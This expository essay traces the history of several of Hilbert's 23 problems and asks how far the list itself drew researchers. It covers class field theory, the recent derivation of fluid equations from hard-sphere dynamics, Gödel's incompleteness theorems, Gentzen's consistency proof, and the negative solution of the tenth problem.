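### Bernstein and Bieberbach

Bernstein's solution of the nineteenth problem in 1904 is the best evidence that the list itself could attract people. The problem asks whether solutions to certain equations from the calculus of variations must always be analytic, meaning that they can be written as a power series near every point. Corry, in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, describes the nineteenth as part of mainstream research, connected to physics and to Hilbert's long-standing interests. So the field was already active in 1900, although Hilbert's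 question was new.

Gray says it would take more than one book to describe what the field went on to produce, and he traces much of it to work that the nineteenth problem inspired. It is hard to say how much of this the list caused, since Hilbert and many of his students were working in the same area. Bernstein is better evidence of the list's influence because he was not one of Hilbert's students.

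The eighteenth problem combines three questions. One is whether repeating patterns in a space of any given dimension have only finitely many essentially different symmetry groups. Crystallographers had catalogued the patterns of ordinary space before 1900, and Ludwig Bieberbach proved finiteness for every dimension, in 1908 according to Gray and in 1910 according to the Simons Foundation. His results also confirmed the known totals of 17 patterns in the plane and 219 in three dimensions. Karl Reinhardt answered another question, on tilings of space, in 1928. The last is how densely equal spheres can be packed. Johannes Kepler conjectured the answer in 1611 and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998, though the full computer verification took about two more decades.

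Gray attributes Bieberbach's choice to a wish for fame. This is a judgment about the character of a man he calls "opportunistic and power-seeking", and Gray cites nothing Bieberbach wrote about the choice. The sphere-packing question did not need a list to become known.

### Number fields and sums of squares

The ninth problem is to find a general reciprocity law. For two odd primes, the classical law relates whether some square leaves the same remainder as the first prime when divided by the second to the same question with the primes swapped. For example, 4² leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Because 5 is one more than a multiple of 4, the law implies that some square leaves the same remainder as 11 when divided by 5, and 1² does. Hilbert wanted such laws for number systems beyond the ordinary integers. The eleventh problem is to determine when two quadratic forms, polynomials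 such as *x*² + 4*xy* + *y*², represent the same set of numbers. The twelfth is to extend a theorem of Leopold Kronecker that describes a whole class of number fields in terms of roots of 1. Kronecker had hoped to extend it himself and called this his *Jugendtraum*, the dream of his youth.

All three problems grew out of older work, and the people who solved them had other connections to the subject. Takagi had studied under Hilbert while writing a thesis for the University of Tokyo, and he published his crucial step in 1920. Emil Artin came across it in 1923, "almost by accident" in Gray's words, and his work on it enabled Helmut Hasse to solve the ninth problem in 1927. Hasse had already solved an important case of the eleventh in 1923. If the list had been organising the field, a young number theorist like Artin would probably have been looking for Takagi's paper. Hilbert's report and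 teaching seem more likely than the list to have connected these people.

The outcome was class field theory, which classifies many of the extensions of a number field and became a central part of number theory. The Simons Foundation says the twelfth problem gave rise to it. The problem is still unresolved, and in 1947 Weil wrote that neither Hilbert's own conjectures nor his pupils' work had yet produced a solution. If the three doctoral students who wrote theses on it followed Hilbert's faulty statement, then the list, or the teaching behind it, delayed them somewhat. Nobody has measured the delay, though, and the problem did little harm overall because it led to a major theory.

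The seventeenth problem came out of Hilbert's own research. The question is whether every function that is never negative for real inputs is a sum of squares of rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials. Squares of polynomials are not always enough. For example, *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ + 1 − 3*x*²*y*² is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Artin proved in 1927 that the answer is yes. Gray dates the proof to 1926 and adds that it covered a restricted but very general case. Artin used a theory of ordered fields that he and Otto Schreier were developing, which became the basis of what mathematicians now call real algebra. Hilbert was the source of the question, so he may well have redirected Artin to it, but no statement from Artin confirms this.

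### The seventh and the fifth

A positive answer to Hilbert's seventh problem implies, for instance, that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. Similar questions were well established by 1900. Ferdinand Lindemann, Hilbert's doctoral supervisor, had proved in 1882 that π is transcendental. Gelfond, in the Soviet Union, solved the seventh problem in 1934, and Schneider solved it independently later that year. Hilbert had expected the problem to outlast the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Graves its solution surprised him.

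New methods had probably brought Hilbert's seventh problem within reach by 1934, when Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider solved it independently, so the list can at most have hastened the solution by drawing both men to the problem. In the 1960s Alan Baker extended their theorem to combinations of several logarithms, which gave number theorists a way to bound the solutions of many equations.

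The fifth problem is about Lie groups, which are continuous families of transformations, such as the rotations of a sphere, that can be combined and reversed. Sophus Lie built the theory on the assumption that the functions involved were differentiable, so that he could use calculus. Hilbert asked whether this assumption follows from the others. The question had already arisen in nineteenth-century work on the geometry of space, since Hermann von Helmholtz had assumed only continuity when he studied how rigid bodies move. Corry reports that Hilbert settled the case of the plane in November 1901 with a topological approach that was innovative at the time. John von Neumann and Lev Pontrjagin dealt with important special cases in 1933 and 1934. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin completed the solution in 1952, although the Simons Foundation notes that a more general version of the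 question is still open.

Gray quotes the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre saying in 1986 that, as a young topologist, he had "really wanted to solve" the fifth problem but "could get nowhere". Serre thought the solution had "all but killed the problem", leaving only one hard question, whose answer would have no application that he could see. He may have been too harsh, since Mikhail Gromov had used the 1952 theorem in 1981 to prove a major result on how fast infinite groups grow. But Serre's experience shows that a prestigious problem can occupy very able people who get nothing from it. Histories of the list rarely count them, because they left no solution to trace.

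### The sixth problem as a test of neglect

The sixth problem suggests that being on Hilbert's list was not enough to attract researchers. Corry's impression from the status reports that mathematicians wrote over the century is that it received the least attention of the 23. Many historians dismissed it as a slip, but Corry argues that it was central to Hilbert's thinking and the only problem on the list that occupied him continually, from at least 1894 until 1932. He thinks the immediate trigger for the problem may have been a talk in Munich in 1899, in which Ludwig Boltzmann discussed related ideas and declined to "lift the veil that conceals the future". Hilbert opened his Paris lecture by asking who would not be glad to lift it.

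One reason the sixth problem was neglected is that Hilbert set no clear criteria for a solution. He asked for axioms for the physical sciences, starting with probability and mechanics. Andrey Kolmogorov provided them for probability in the 1930s. His axioms give the set of all possible outcomes a probability of 1 and add the probabilities of events that cannot happen together. But in 1900 Hilbert had already cited recent work on the subject by Georg Bohlmann, a Göttingen insurance mathematician, so it is uncertain how much Kolmogorov owed to the list.

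For mechanics, Hilbert suggested working out the limiting processes that lead from atoms to the laws of continuous matter, which Boltzmann had only indicated. This involves three descriptions of a gas. At the smallest scale, *N* hard balls of diameter *ε* bounce off one another according to Newton's laws. Boltzmann's equation of 1872 describes only how many particles are near each position with each velocity. The fluid equations, such as the Navier–Stokes equations, describe only the gas's density, velocity and temperature. Hilbert himself worked on the step from Boltzmann's equation to the fluid equations, and in 1912 he published a special class of solutions.

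The step from Newton to Boltzmann was harder, and it took decades for anyone to state it as a precise problem. Harold Grad did so by letting *N* grow and *ε* shrink while, in three dimensions, keeping *Nε*² constant, which fixes how often particles collide. Boltzmann's equation also needs particles to be statistically independent before they collide, and repeated collisions can destroy that independence. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the equation holds for a short time, before many repeated collisions have occurred. This was too short a time to derive the fluid equations, which requires letting the collision rate go to infinity and so amounts to following the gas for an unlimited time.

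Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed Lanford's time limit for a gas of hard balls in infinite space, where the balls eventually fly apart. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extended the result to a periodic box, where the balls can keep colliding indefinitely, and combined it with earlier work by others to reach the fluid equations. Their method, which came from research on waves, records every possible history of collisions and cuts the complicated ones into manageable pieces. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics* dates the key idea, splitting long time intervals into short ones, to a semester in 2021 when Yu Deng and Zaher Hani were studying wave turbulence. They later saw that the method might work for particles, and invited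 Xiao Ma to join them after meeting him at a conference in 2023.

So the method came before the problem, which by then belonged to an active field. Deng and colleagues cite a large literature that followed Lanford's theorem, including work from the previous fifteen years by specialists such as Thierry Bodineau and Isabelle Gallagher. Hilbert mostly supplied a name. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, observes that mathematicians now often call this question "Hilbert's 6th problem", although it is a small part of what Hilbert asked for. The name may still have made the problem more attractive to Deng, and it certainly helped to publicise the result.

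Mathematicians disagree about how much of the sixth problem the proof settles. Deng and colleagues claim only the part about deriving fluid equations through Boltzmann's theory, for a dilute gas of hard spheres. The result does not apply to a dense liquid like water, because the share of space that the spheres fill falls to zero in the limit. For example, a million balls with a diameter of one thousandth, in a box with sides of length 1, satisfy *Nε*² = 1 but fill only about 0.05% of the box. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the proof produces a rescaled gas and not a true fluid, and that a full solution would cover all densities and avoid Boltzmann's equation as an intermediate step. The point about density is fair, but the demand to avoid Boltzmann's equation goes beyond what Hilbert wrote, since he suggested developing Boltzmann's work.

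The award text in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng* says that the three "solved part of the problem" and that the larger question remains "essentially unsolved". Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026. The citation, as given in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Yu Deng*, credited him with deriving Boltzmann's equation for rarefied gases and did not mention Hilbert. Kenig's bibliography of August 2026 lists the 2024 paper as accepted by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and the 2025 paper only as a preprint.

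*Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the proof for the Bourbaki seminar in January. It described the proof as a major advance on one of Hilbert's questions and the case of longer-range forces as still completely open. Work has continued quickly since then. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, 2026) replaces hard balls with particles that push on one another over short distances, and cites a manuscript on a related case that OpenAI released in September. Researchers are now busy with the sixth problem, more than a century after Hilbert posed it, because they had a precise question and a method that worked.

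### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of fame

The Riemann hypothesis poses the opposite difficulty, because mathematicians already knew it mattered and were working hard on it when Hilbert listed it. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers, by establishing a weaker fact about where Riemann's zeta function is zero.

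Hilbert may have added to the Riemann hypothesis's prestige. Graves calls it the "glaring holdout" among the 23 problems, and Gray thinks the unsolved problems gained extra prestige after the Second World War because they had resisted solution for so long. But the hypothesis would probably have stayed just as famous without a place on the list, as Fermat's Last Theorem did. The Simons Foundation still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unresolved in June 2026. Any extra effort the list attracted was small compared with the interest the hypothesis already had, and it would be very hard to detect.

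### The problems sorted by effect

The table places each problem under the effect that best fits its history. "Weak" means the placement depends mainly on the order of events or on somebody's inference about a solver's motives. Most entries are weak, and several could reasonably go under a different effect. The third problem, for example, would count as naming if Dehn would have found his invariant just as soon without Hilbert's encouragement.

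| Most likely effect | Problem | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting | 19, analytic solutions | Bernstein, working in Paris, answered Hilbert's new question within four years | Moderate |
| Redirecting | 18, symmetry groups | Gray thinks Bieberbach wanted the fame | Weak |
| Redirecting | 17, sums of squares | The question came from Hilbert's own research | Weak |
| Speeding up | 3, cutting up polyhedra | Others were already working on it, and Hilbert's student solved it at once | Weak |
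| Speeding up | 7, transcendental numbers | Two people solved it independently in the same year | Weak |
| Speeding up | 5, Lie groups | It was an older question, and it attracted ambitious people, including some who failed | Weak |
| Naming | 8, Riemann hypothesis | It had been famous for decades before 1900 | Fairly strong |
| Naming | 6, axioms for physics | Few people took it up until Grad and Lanford had made one part precise | Moderate for gases, weak for probability |
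| Naming | 9 and 11, reciprocity and quadratic forms | Hilbert's report and teaching had already shaped the field | Weak |
| Misdirecting, in part | 12, Kronecker's theorem | Hilbert's statement contained mistakes, though a major theory grew from the problem | Weak |

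## Hilbert's second and tenth problems and the fields their negative answers opened

Hilbert's tenth problem was resolved negatively, by a proof that what it asked for cannot exist, and many writers say the same of his second. Hilbert had allowed for such answers in his Paris lecture. He recalled that people had tried in vain to build a perpetual motion machine until physicists asked how the forces of nature must be related if no such machine is possible. This "inverted question", he said, led to the law of the conservation of energy.

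The impossibility proofs of the 1930s also led to modern proof theory, which studies proofs as mathematical objects, and to computability theory, which studies what a step-by-step procedure can and cannot work out. Both subjects touch problems on Hilbert's list, but that does not by itself show that the list founded them.

### The second problem and Peano's reply

In his second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. He knew how to prove this for geometry by matching geometrical objects with numbers, so that every axiom of geometry became a fact about numbers and any contradiction in geometry would also appear in arithmetic. There was nothing more basic to reduce arithmetic to, so he called for a direct proof.

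Hilbert used "arithmetic" to mean the real numbers, which include irrational numbers such as √2. His axioms were the usual rules of calculation and two axioms of continuity, one of which stated that adding further numbers to the system would break the other axioms. He was convinced that mathematicians could prove the axioms consistent by adapting known methods of reasoning about irrational numbers. He thought the proof would also establish that the real numbers exist, because for him a mathematical concept existed if it could never lead to a contradiction. In the same passage he assumed that the true statements about the real numbers are exactly those that follow from the axioms in finitely many steps.

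After the lecture, Peano objected that his Italian colleagues had nearly done this already, referring partly to a talk that Alessandro Padoa was about to give at the same congress. Grattan-Guinness adds that Padoa later discussed the second problem in *L'Enseignement Mathématique*, in one of the earliest papers on any Hilbert problem, and that Hilbert did not mention the Italian work when he reprinted his list in 1901. Peano was partly right about the axioms, but Padoa showed that axioms were compatible by finding objects that satisfied all of them. Hilbert had already used this method for geometry, and it only moved the question of compatibility to whatever theory described the objects. Most modern discussions of the second problem are nonetheless about the whole numbers, the subject of Peano's axioms.

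Hilbert sketched a direct consistency proof for a very simple axiom system in 1904, and then his work on the question stalled. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, gives several reasons. Poincaré objected in 1906 that Hilbert's argument used mathematical induction to justify induction. Hilbert also lacked a precise enough formal logic, and he turned to other parts of mathematics and to physics. Others in his circle kept the question in mind. When his Göttingen colleague Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory in 1908, he wrote that a consistency proof was essential and that he did not have one. But the problem's prominence on Hilbert's list does not seem to have drawn many outsiders to work on it.

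### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert came back to the subject in 1917, after Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), which derived a large part of mathematics in a formal logical system. At first he thought their work had essentially settled consistency. He gave up that view around 1920, when his former student Hermann Weyl was siding with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected many standard arguments about infinite collections.

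Hilbert presented his answer, which historians call Hilbert's programme, in Hamburg in 1921. Mathematicians would first write all of classical mathematics as a formal system, with fixed symbols, axioms and rules of inference. They would then prove, using only "finitary" reasoning, that no derivation in the system ends in a contradiction. Finitary reasoning deals with concrete finite objects and never treats an infinite collection as complete. A typical finitary fact is that || followed by ||| gives the same row of strokes as ||| followed by ||. Proofs in a formal system are also finite rows of symbols, so Hilbert thought that even Brouwer would have to accept finitary conclusions about them.

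Zach explains how such a consistency proof was supposed to work in the simplest case. Suppose someone has derived 0 = 1 using one abstract term, which stands for "a number with property A, if there is one". Replacing the term everywhere with 0 turns each use of its axiom into a numerical statement that one can check. If one of these statements is false, then 0 lacks property A and some other number, say 7, has it, so replacing the term with 7 instead makes them all true. Either way, the derivation now starts from true numerical statements, and simple inferences from true statements cannot end in 0 = 1, so the supposed derivation is impossible.

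The method becomes extremely complicated when abstract terms contain other abstract terms. Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann published a flawed consistency proof for a larger system in 1925, and John von Neumann soon gave a correct one for a system without induction. In 1928 Hilbert told the international congress in Bologna that the consistency proof for number theory was complete and that the proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, lacked only an elementary theorem.

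### Gödel's sentence

In September 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel announced at a conference in Königsberg that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Hilbert said "We must know. We shall know" at the end of a lecture in the same city the next day.

Gödel's proof rests on turning statements about formulas into statements about numbers. He gave each symbol a code number, such as 1 for 0 and 3 for *f*, the sign for "the next number after". To code a row of symbols, he raised the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to the powers given by the symbols' codes and multiplied the results. The expression *f*0, which denotes the number 1, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factorising 24 recovers the expression, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Proofs are rows of formulas, so they have code numbers as well, and a calculation can determine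 whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another.

The system has a formula with a blank, marked *n*, that expresses "the formula obtained by writing the number *n* into the blank of formula number *n* has no proof". This formula has its own code number, *q*. Writing *q* into its blank gives a formula G, which expresses that the formula obtained by writing *q* into the blank of formula number *q* has no proof. That formula is G itself, so G is true exactly when G has no proof in the system.

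If G had a proof, some number would code it. A finite calculation inside the system could confirm this, so the system would also disprove G and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, which makes G true. Gödel also showed that the system contains no disproof of G, but for this he needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936.

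The second incompleteness theorem follows from formalising the previous paragraph's argument, that G is true if the system is consistent, inside the system itself. A proof within the system of its own consistency would then yield a proof of G, which a consistent system cannot contain. Von Neumann, who had heard Gödel's announcement in Königsberg, worked this out independently and wrote to Gödel, who already had the result. It damaged Hilbert's programme because every finitary method used so far seemed to fit inside *Principia*, so any finitary proof of *Principia*'s consistency would have become a proof within *Principia* itself. Von Neumann soon found the error in Ackermann's argument.

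Gödel was more cautious than his readers about what his theorem meant for Hilbert's programme. Gray quotes his remark that the theorem did "not contradict Hilbert's formalistic viewpoint", since there might be finitary arguments that his formal system could not express. Few logicians now think that enough such arguments exist to rescue the programme as Hilbert first conceived it.

### Gentzen's proof

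In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, who worked in Hilbert's tradition, published a proof that the arithmetic of the whole numbers is consistent. It uses ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, and later ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one after all the finite towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. For example, any step down from ω lands on a finite number, from which only finitely many more steps down are possible.

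Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in arithmetic and described reduction steps that rewrite part of a proof and always lower its ordinal. Because the ordinals cannot decrease forever, repeating the steps must lead to a proof of a simple kind that cannot end in a contradiction. The only assumption from outside arithmetic is that there are no infinite descents below ε₀. Gödel's second theorem implies that any proof of arithmetic's consistency needs some such assumption.

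Proof theorists have since measured other axiom systems by how far up the ordinals a consistency proof must go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Gentzen's work marks the start of proof theory after Gödel and of attempts to carry out Hilbert's programme with somewhat stronger methods than Hilbert allowed. Gentzen would hardly have needed ordinals if Gödel's answer had been positive, so here a negative result clearly produced a research field.

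### Which question did Gödel answer?

Gödel was working on Hilbert's programme of the 1920s, though his results are usually linked to the second problem. According to Kleene's memoir *Kurt Gödel* (1987), Gödel began work on the consistency problem of Hilbert's school in 1930. Zach's essay on the 1931 paper, *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, traces his interest in logic to lectures by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, two talks that Brouwer gave in Vienna in 1928, and a textbook that Hilbert and Ackermann published that year. The textbook left open whether the standard rules of logic are complete, meaning that they can prove every logical truth. Gödel showed in his 1929 dissertation that they are, and then turned to consistency.

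Gödel's own account fits this. In a text he wrote for the logician Hao Wang, which the web page *Kurt Gödel* reproduces, he called it "mysterious" that Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of analysis directly by finitary methods. Gödel planned instead to advance Hilbert's programme by reducing analysis to arithmetic. For that he needed to define truth for arithmetical statements within arithmetic, and he found this was impossible. Provability could be defined there, so truth and provability had to differ, and this led him to the result that ended the programme.

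Glasman (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, puts more weight on continuity. He argues that Gödel overturned two beliefs Hilbert had held since the Paris lecture, namely that every well-posed question has an answer and that mathematicians could prove their axioms consistent. This is right about Hilbert, but it explains little about how the consistency question reached Gödel, who could have learned everything he needed from publications of the 1920s. Hilbert's 1900 question also differed from the one that reached Gödel, because it concerned the real numbers and did not restrict the proof to finitary methods.

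Whether the second problem has a negative answer depends on how one reads it. Zach says that it does, but he describes the result as ruling out a *finitary* proof, a condition Hilbert added later. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Hilbert program* includes the question of whether people are confusing the problem with the programme, and the Simons Foundation marks the problem "It's complicated". A partly positive answer is also defensible. Sieg reports in *Proof theory* (1998) that logicians can develop most of classical analysis in theories that prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what ordinary arithmetic proves. If one of those theories led to 0 = 1, arithmetic would too, and Gentzen's proof rules that out for anyone who accepts his descent principle.

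Gödel's theorem changed logic much more than it changed the rest of mathematics. Glasman points out that set theory failed the test its defenders had set but kept its place as the foundation of mathematics anyway. He attributes this partly to Hilbert's victory over his opponents, including Brouwer, whom Hilbert had removed from the board of Germany's leading mathematical journal in 1928.

### The decision problem for logic

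A second large aim of Hilbert's school in the 1920s was to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem*, which was to find a method that would take any formula of first-order logic and determine, in finitely many steps, whether it is valid, meaning true however one interprets its symbols. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". The formula "For every *x* there is a *y* such that *Q*(*x*, *y*)" is not valid. It is true of the whole numbers if *Q* means "is less than", but false if *Q* means "is greater than", because no whole number is less than 0.

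The decision problem is not among the 23 problems, though Zach traces it to Hilbert's declaration in Paris that mathematics has no *ignorabimus*. It came up in Hilbert's 1905 lectures and became a main goal in the 1920s, when several members of his school solved special cases. Finding a decision method would have been enough for a positive answer, but proving that none exists first required specifying what counts as a method.

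Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did so independently in 1936. Church, at Princeton, used a formal calculus of functions he had devised, and he had also learned from the course Gödel gave there in 1933–34. Turing, who had heard about the decision problem in Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge, described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. He proved that no such machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A general method for deciding whether formulas are provable would therefore also determine whether any given machine prints the symbol, so no such method exists.

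### The tenth problem

Hilbert's tenth problem takes up a single sentence in print, without commentary, and he left it out of the spoken lecture. It concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers. The equation *x*² + *y*² = 5 has the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 2, while *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. Hilbert asked for a process that would show, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. He worded the problem as if such a process existed. It does not matter whether negative solutions count, because every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares and one can substitute such a sum for each unknown.

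In 1944 the American logician Emil Post wrote that the tenth problem "begs for an unsolvability proof". His student Martin Davis took this up, working with sets of numbers instead of single equations. A set is Diophantine if some polynomial equation containing *a* and some unknowns has a solution exactly when *a* belongs to the set. The composite numbers are one example, because *a* is composite exactly when *a* = (*x* + 2)(*y* + 2) for some non-negative integers *x* and *y*.

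A set is listable if a computer program could print its members one after another, perhaps without ever finishing. Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all combinations of *a* and the unknowns and print *a* whenever the equation holds. Around 1950 Davis conjectured the converse, that every listable set is Diophantine. This was a bold conjecture because it meant that polynomial equations could express anything a program could list. Davis came close to proving it by showing that every listable set has a description that is Diophantine except for one clause of the form "for every *k* up to *y*".

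Julia Robinson, a mathematician in Berkeley, approached the problem from the opposite direction, by asking whether exponentiation is Diophantine. This would require an equation containing *a*, *b* and *c* that has a solution exactly when *a* = *b* to the power *c*. In 1952 she showed that it would be enough to find only a Diophantine relation between two numbers *a* and *b* in which *b* grows roughly exponentially. More exactly, *b* must never exceed *a* to the power *a*, but for every fixed *k*, some pair must have *b* larger than *a* to the power *k*.

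Davis and the philosopher Hilary Putnam then removed the "for every" clause by allowing unknowns in exponents, but their proof relied on a then unproved assumption about prime numbers. Robinson removed the need for this assumption, and in 1961 the three published the theorem that every listable set has an exponential Diophantine description, meaning an equation in which expressions such as 2 to the power *x* may appear. Davis's conjecture would now follow from the existence of a single relation of the kind Robinson had described. The reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews* called the results "superficially related to Hilbert's tenth problem" and doubted that the conjecture was plausible.

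Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, found the relation in January 1970. It pairs each number *u* with the Fibonacci number at position 2*u*. The Fibonacci sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, with each number after the first two being the sum of the two before it. The relation therefore pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 8 and 4 with 21, and these values grow exponentially. The hard part was to tie each value to its position using only polynomial equations.

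He did this with another family of sequences. Each starts with 0 and 1, and every later term is a fixed number *m* times the previous term, minus the term before that. With *m* = 10 the sequence runs 0, 1, 10, 99, 980. Dividing these terms by *m* − 2, which is 8, leaves remainders 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which are the terms' positions. Dividing them by *m* − 3, which is 7, leaves the same remainders as dividing the Fibonacci values 0, 1, 3, 8, 21 by 7. If *m* is large enough, one term therefore encodes both a position and the value that goes with it. Neighbouring terms *x* and *y* satisfy the polynomial equation *x*² − *mxy* + *y*² = 1, so the construction stays Diophantine.

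Remainders repeat in cycles, so Matiyasevich also had to make sure that the position was not off by a full cycle. He used the fact that if the square of a Fibonacci number divides the Fibonacci number at position *k*, then the unsquared number divides *k*. For example, 3² divides 144, the Fibonacci number at position 12, and 3 divides 12.

### Why no algorithm can exist

Matiyasevich's result completed the proof that the listable sets and the Diophantine sets are the same. The negative answer to the tenth problem also requires a listable set whose membership no program can decide, and logicians had known of such sets since the 1930s. If all computer programs are numbered, one such set, K, consists of the numbers *n* for which program *n* eventually stops when its input is *n*. K is listable because one can run all the programs side by side on their own numbers, a few steps at a time, and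 print *n* when program *n* stops.

Suppose a program could decide whether any number belongs to K. One could then write a program D that stops on input *n* if *n* is not in K and runs forever if it is. D has a number too, say *d*. By construction, D stops on *d* exactly when *d* is not in K, but by the definition of K, D stops on *d* exactly when *d* is in K. This is a contradiction, so no program decides K.

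Since K is listable, it is Diophantine, which means there is a polynomial equation containing *a* that has a solution exactly when *a* is in K. The process Hilbert asked for would determine whether this equation has a solution for each value of *a*, and would therefore decide K. Since K is undecidable, no such process exists, even for this one family of equations. Mathematicians can still settle many particular equations, and they have general methods for some types.

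The theorem also implies a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic could prove the unsolvability of every Diophantine equation that has no solution. Then one could decide whether any given equation is solvable by searching for a solution and for a proof of unsolvability at the same time, since one of the searches would have to succeed. This would be the process Hilbert asked for, which does not exist. So for every such system, there is an equation that has no solution but that the system cannot prove unsolvable.

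Other well-known questions can also be stated as questions about Diophantine equations. Goldbach's conjecture, which Hilbert mentioned under his eighth problem, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One can write down a particular Diophantine equation that has no solution exactly when the conjecture is true. An algorithm of the kind the tenth problem asked for would therefore have settled the conjecture one way or the other. Gray goes too far in writing that a positive answer to the tenth problem would have answered the conjecture in the negative.

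### What drew people to the tenth problem

The participants left recollections, which is rare for Hilbert's problems. Davis recalled that Post's remark started a lifelong obsession. He had met the problem as Hilbert's tenth, but through a teacher who had noticed that new methods might apply to it. Robinson's teacher Alfred Tarski suspected that not even the powers of 2 form a Diophantine set, and she began by examining that question. She became absorbed in the tenth problem later. In the autobiography that her sister Constance Reid wrote in her voice, she says that year after year, when she blew out the candles on her birthday cake, she wished for somebody to solve it.

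In *My collaboration with Julia Robinson*, Matijasevich (1992; also spelled Matiyasevich) recalls coming to the problem as a second-year student in 1965. His adviser, Sergei Maslov, suggested that he try to prove Diophantine equations undecidable, adding that this was "known as Hilbert's tenth problem, but that does not matter to you". Maslov recommended the problem because his student was good at reducing one decision problem to another, the technique it called for. He also told him not to bother with the American papers, since the Americans had not succeeded.

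Hilbert's name probably did matter to Matiyasevich over the following years. He writes that there was nothing wrong with a young student attacking a famous problem, but that it began to look ridiculous when he kept failing. One professor asked him every time they met whether he had solved it yet. He organised a seminar on the problem that drew five logicians and five number theorists to its first meeting, but he was soon the only one left. By 1969 he had given up. Then a Soviet reviewing journal sent him Robinson's latest paper because his early publications had made him a specialist. He saw at once that it contained a new idea, and he had a proof within weeks.

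Matiyasevich also speculates that the problem might have been solved a decade earlier if one theorem had been published sooner. The divisibility fact depended on this theorem, which Nikolai Vorob'ev proved in 1942 but published only in the 1969 edition of a popular book on Fibonacci numbers. Matiyasevich read that edition in the summer before his discovery, while Robinson did not see it until he sent her a copy in 1970. The problem's fame had kept a few people working on it, but by his account the date of the solution depended on when one of them learned of the theorem.

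### Rings of integers

Number theorists then asked the same question about other number systems. Adding a solution of some polynomial equation to the rational numbers gives a number field, whose ring of integers plays the part that the whole numbers play among the rationals. For √2, the ring consists of the numbers *a* + *b*√2 with *a* and *b* whole. An equation may have solutions in such a ring but none in whole numbers, so an algorithm that tested for solutions in the ring would not immediately solve Hilbert's original problem. But if a polynomial condition picks out the whole numbers within the ring, adding that condition to any equation would let the algorithm test for whole-number solutions. No algorithm can do this for every equation, so in that case none can exist for the ring either.

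Jan Denef and others found conditions of this kind for many rings from the 1970s onwards. Later work by Bjorn Poonen, Alexandra Shlapentokh and others reduced the general case to finding suitable elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations. Each curve must have infinitely many solutions in a smaller number field and gain no essentially new ones in a larger field. In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin showed that suitable curves always exist if a well-known conjecture is true. Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano removed the need for the conjecture in December 2024, using results from additive combinatorics about patterns among prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman gave an independent proof a few weeks later. The answer to Hilbert's tenth problem is therefore negative for the ring of integers of every number field. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists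 for deciding if a polynomial equation has rational solutions.

All this work is called "Hilbert's tenth problem", although Hilbert asked only about whole numbers. The questions come from the 1970 theorem, and since the 2000s the methods have come mostly from research on elliptic curves.

### Did the list create computability theory?

The best argument that the list influenced research depends on the preamble to the lecture. If Zach is right about the roots of the decision problem, a conviction that Hilbert announced in Paris led his school to look for a decision method, and that search led Church and Turing to show that none exists. But Hilbert could have stated this conviction without listing any problems, and he spread it for thirty years through lecture courses, assistants and a textbook. Of the 23 problems, only the tenth asks for a general decision method, and nothing in the record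 connects it with Church and Turing's work of 1936.

Computability theory also came before the tenth problem's negative answer. Proving that the problem has no solution required a precise definition of an algorithm, and that definition was already eight years old when Post recommended the problem. Gray dates the logicians' return to Hilbert's problems to the 1960s and 1970s. The high point was the 1966 Fields Medal for Paul Cohen, who had completed a negative answer to the first problem by showing that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, Cantor's claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel had already shown that the axioms cannot refute it. Cohen's technique, forcing, became one of the main tools of set theory, so the first problem, like the tenth, helped to develop a field that already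 existed.

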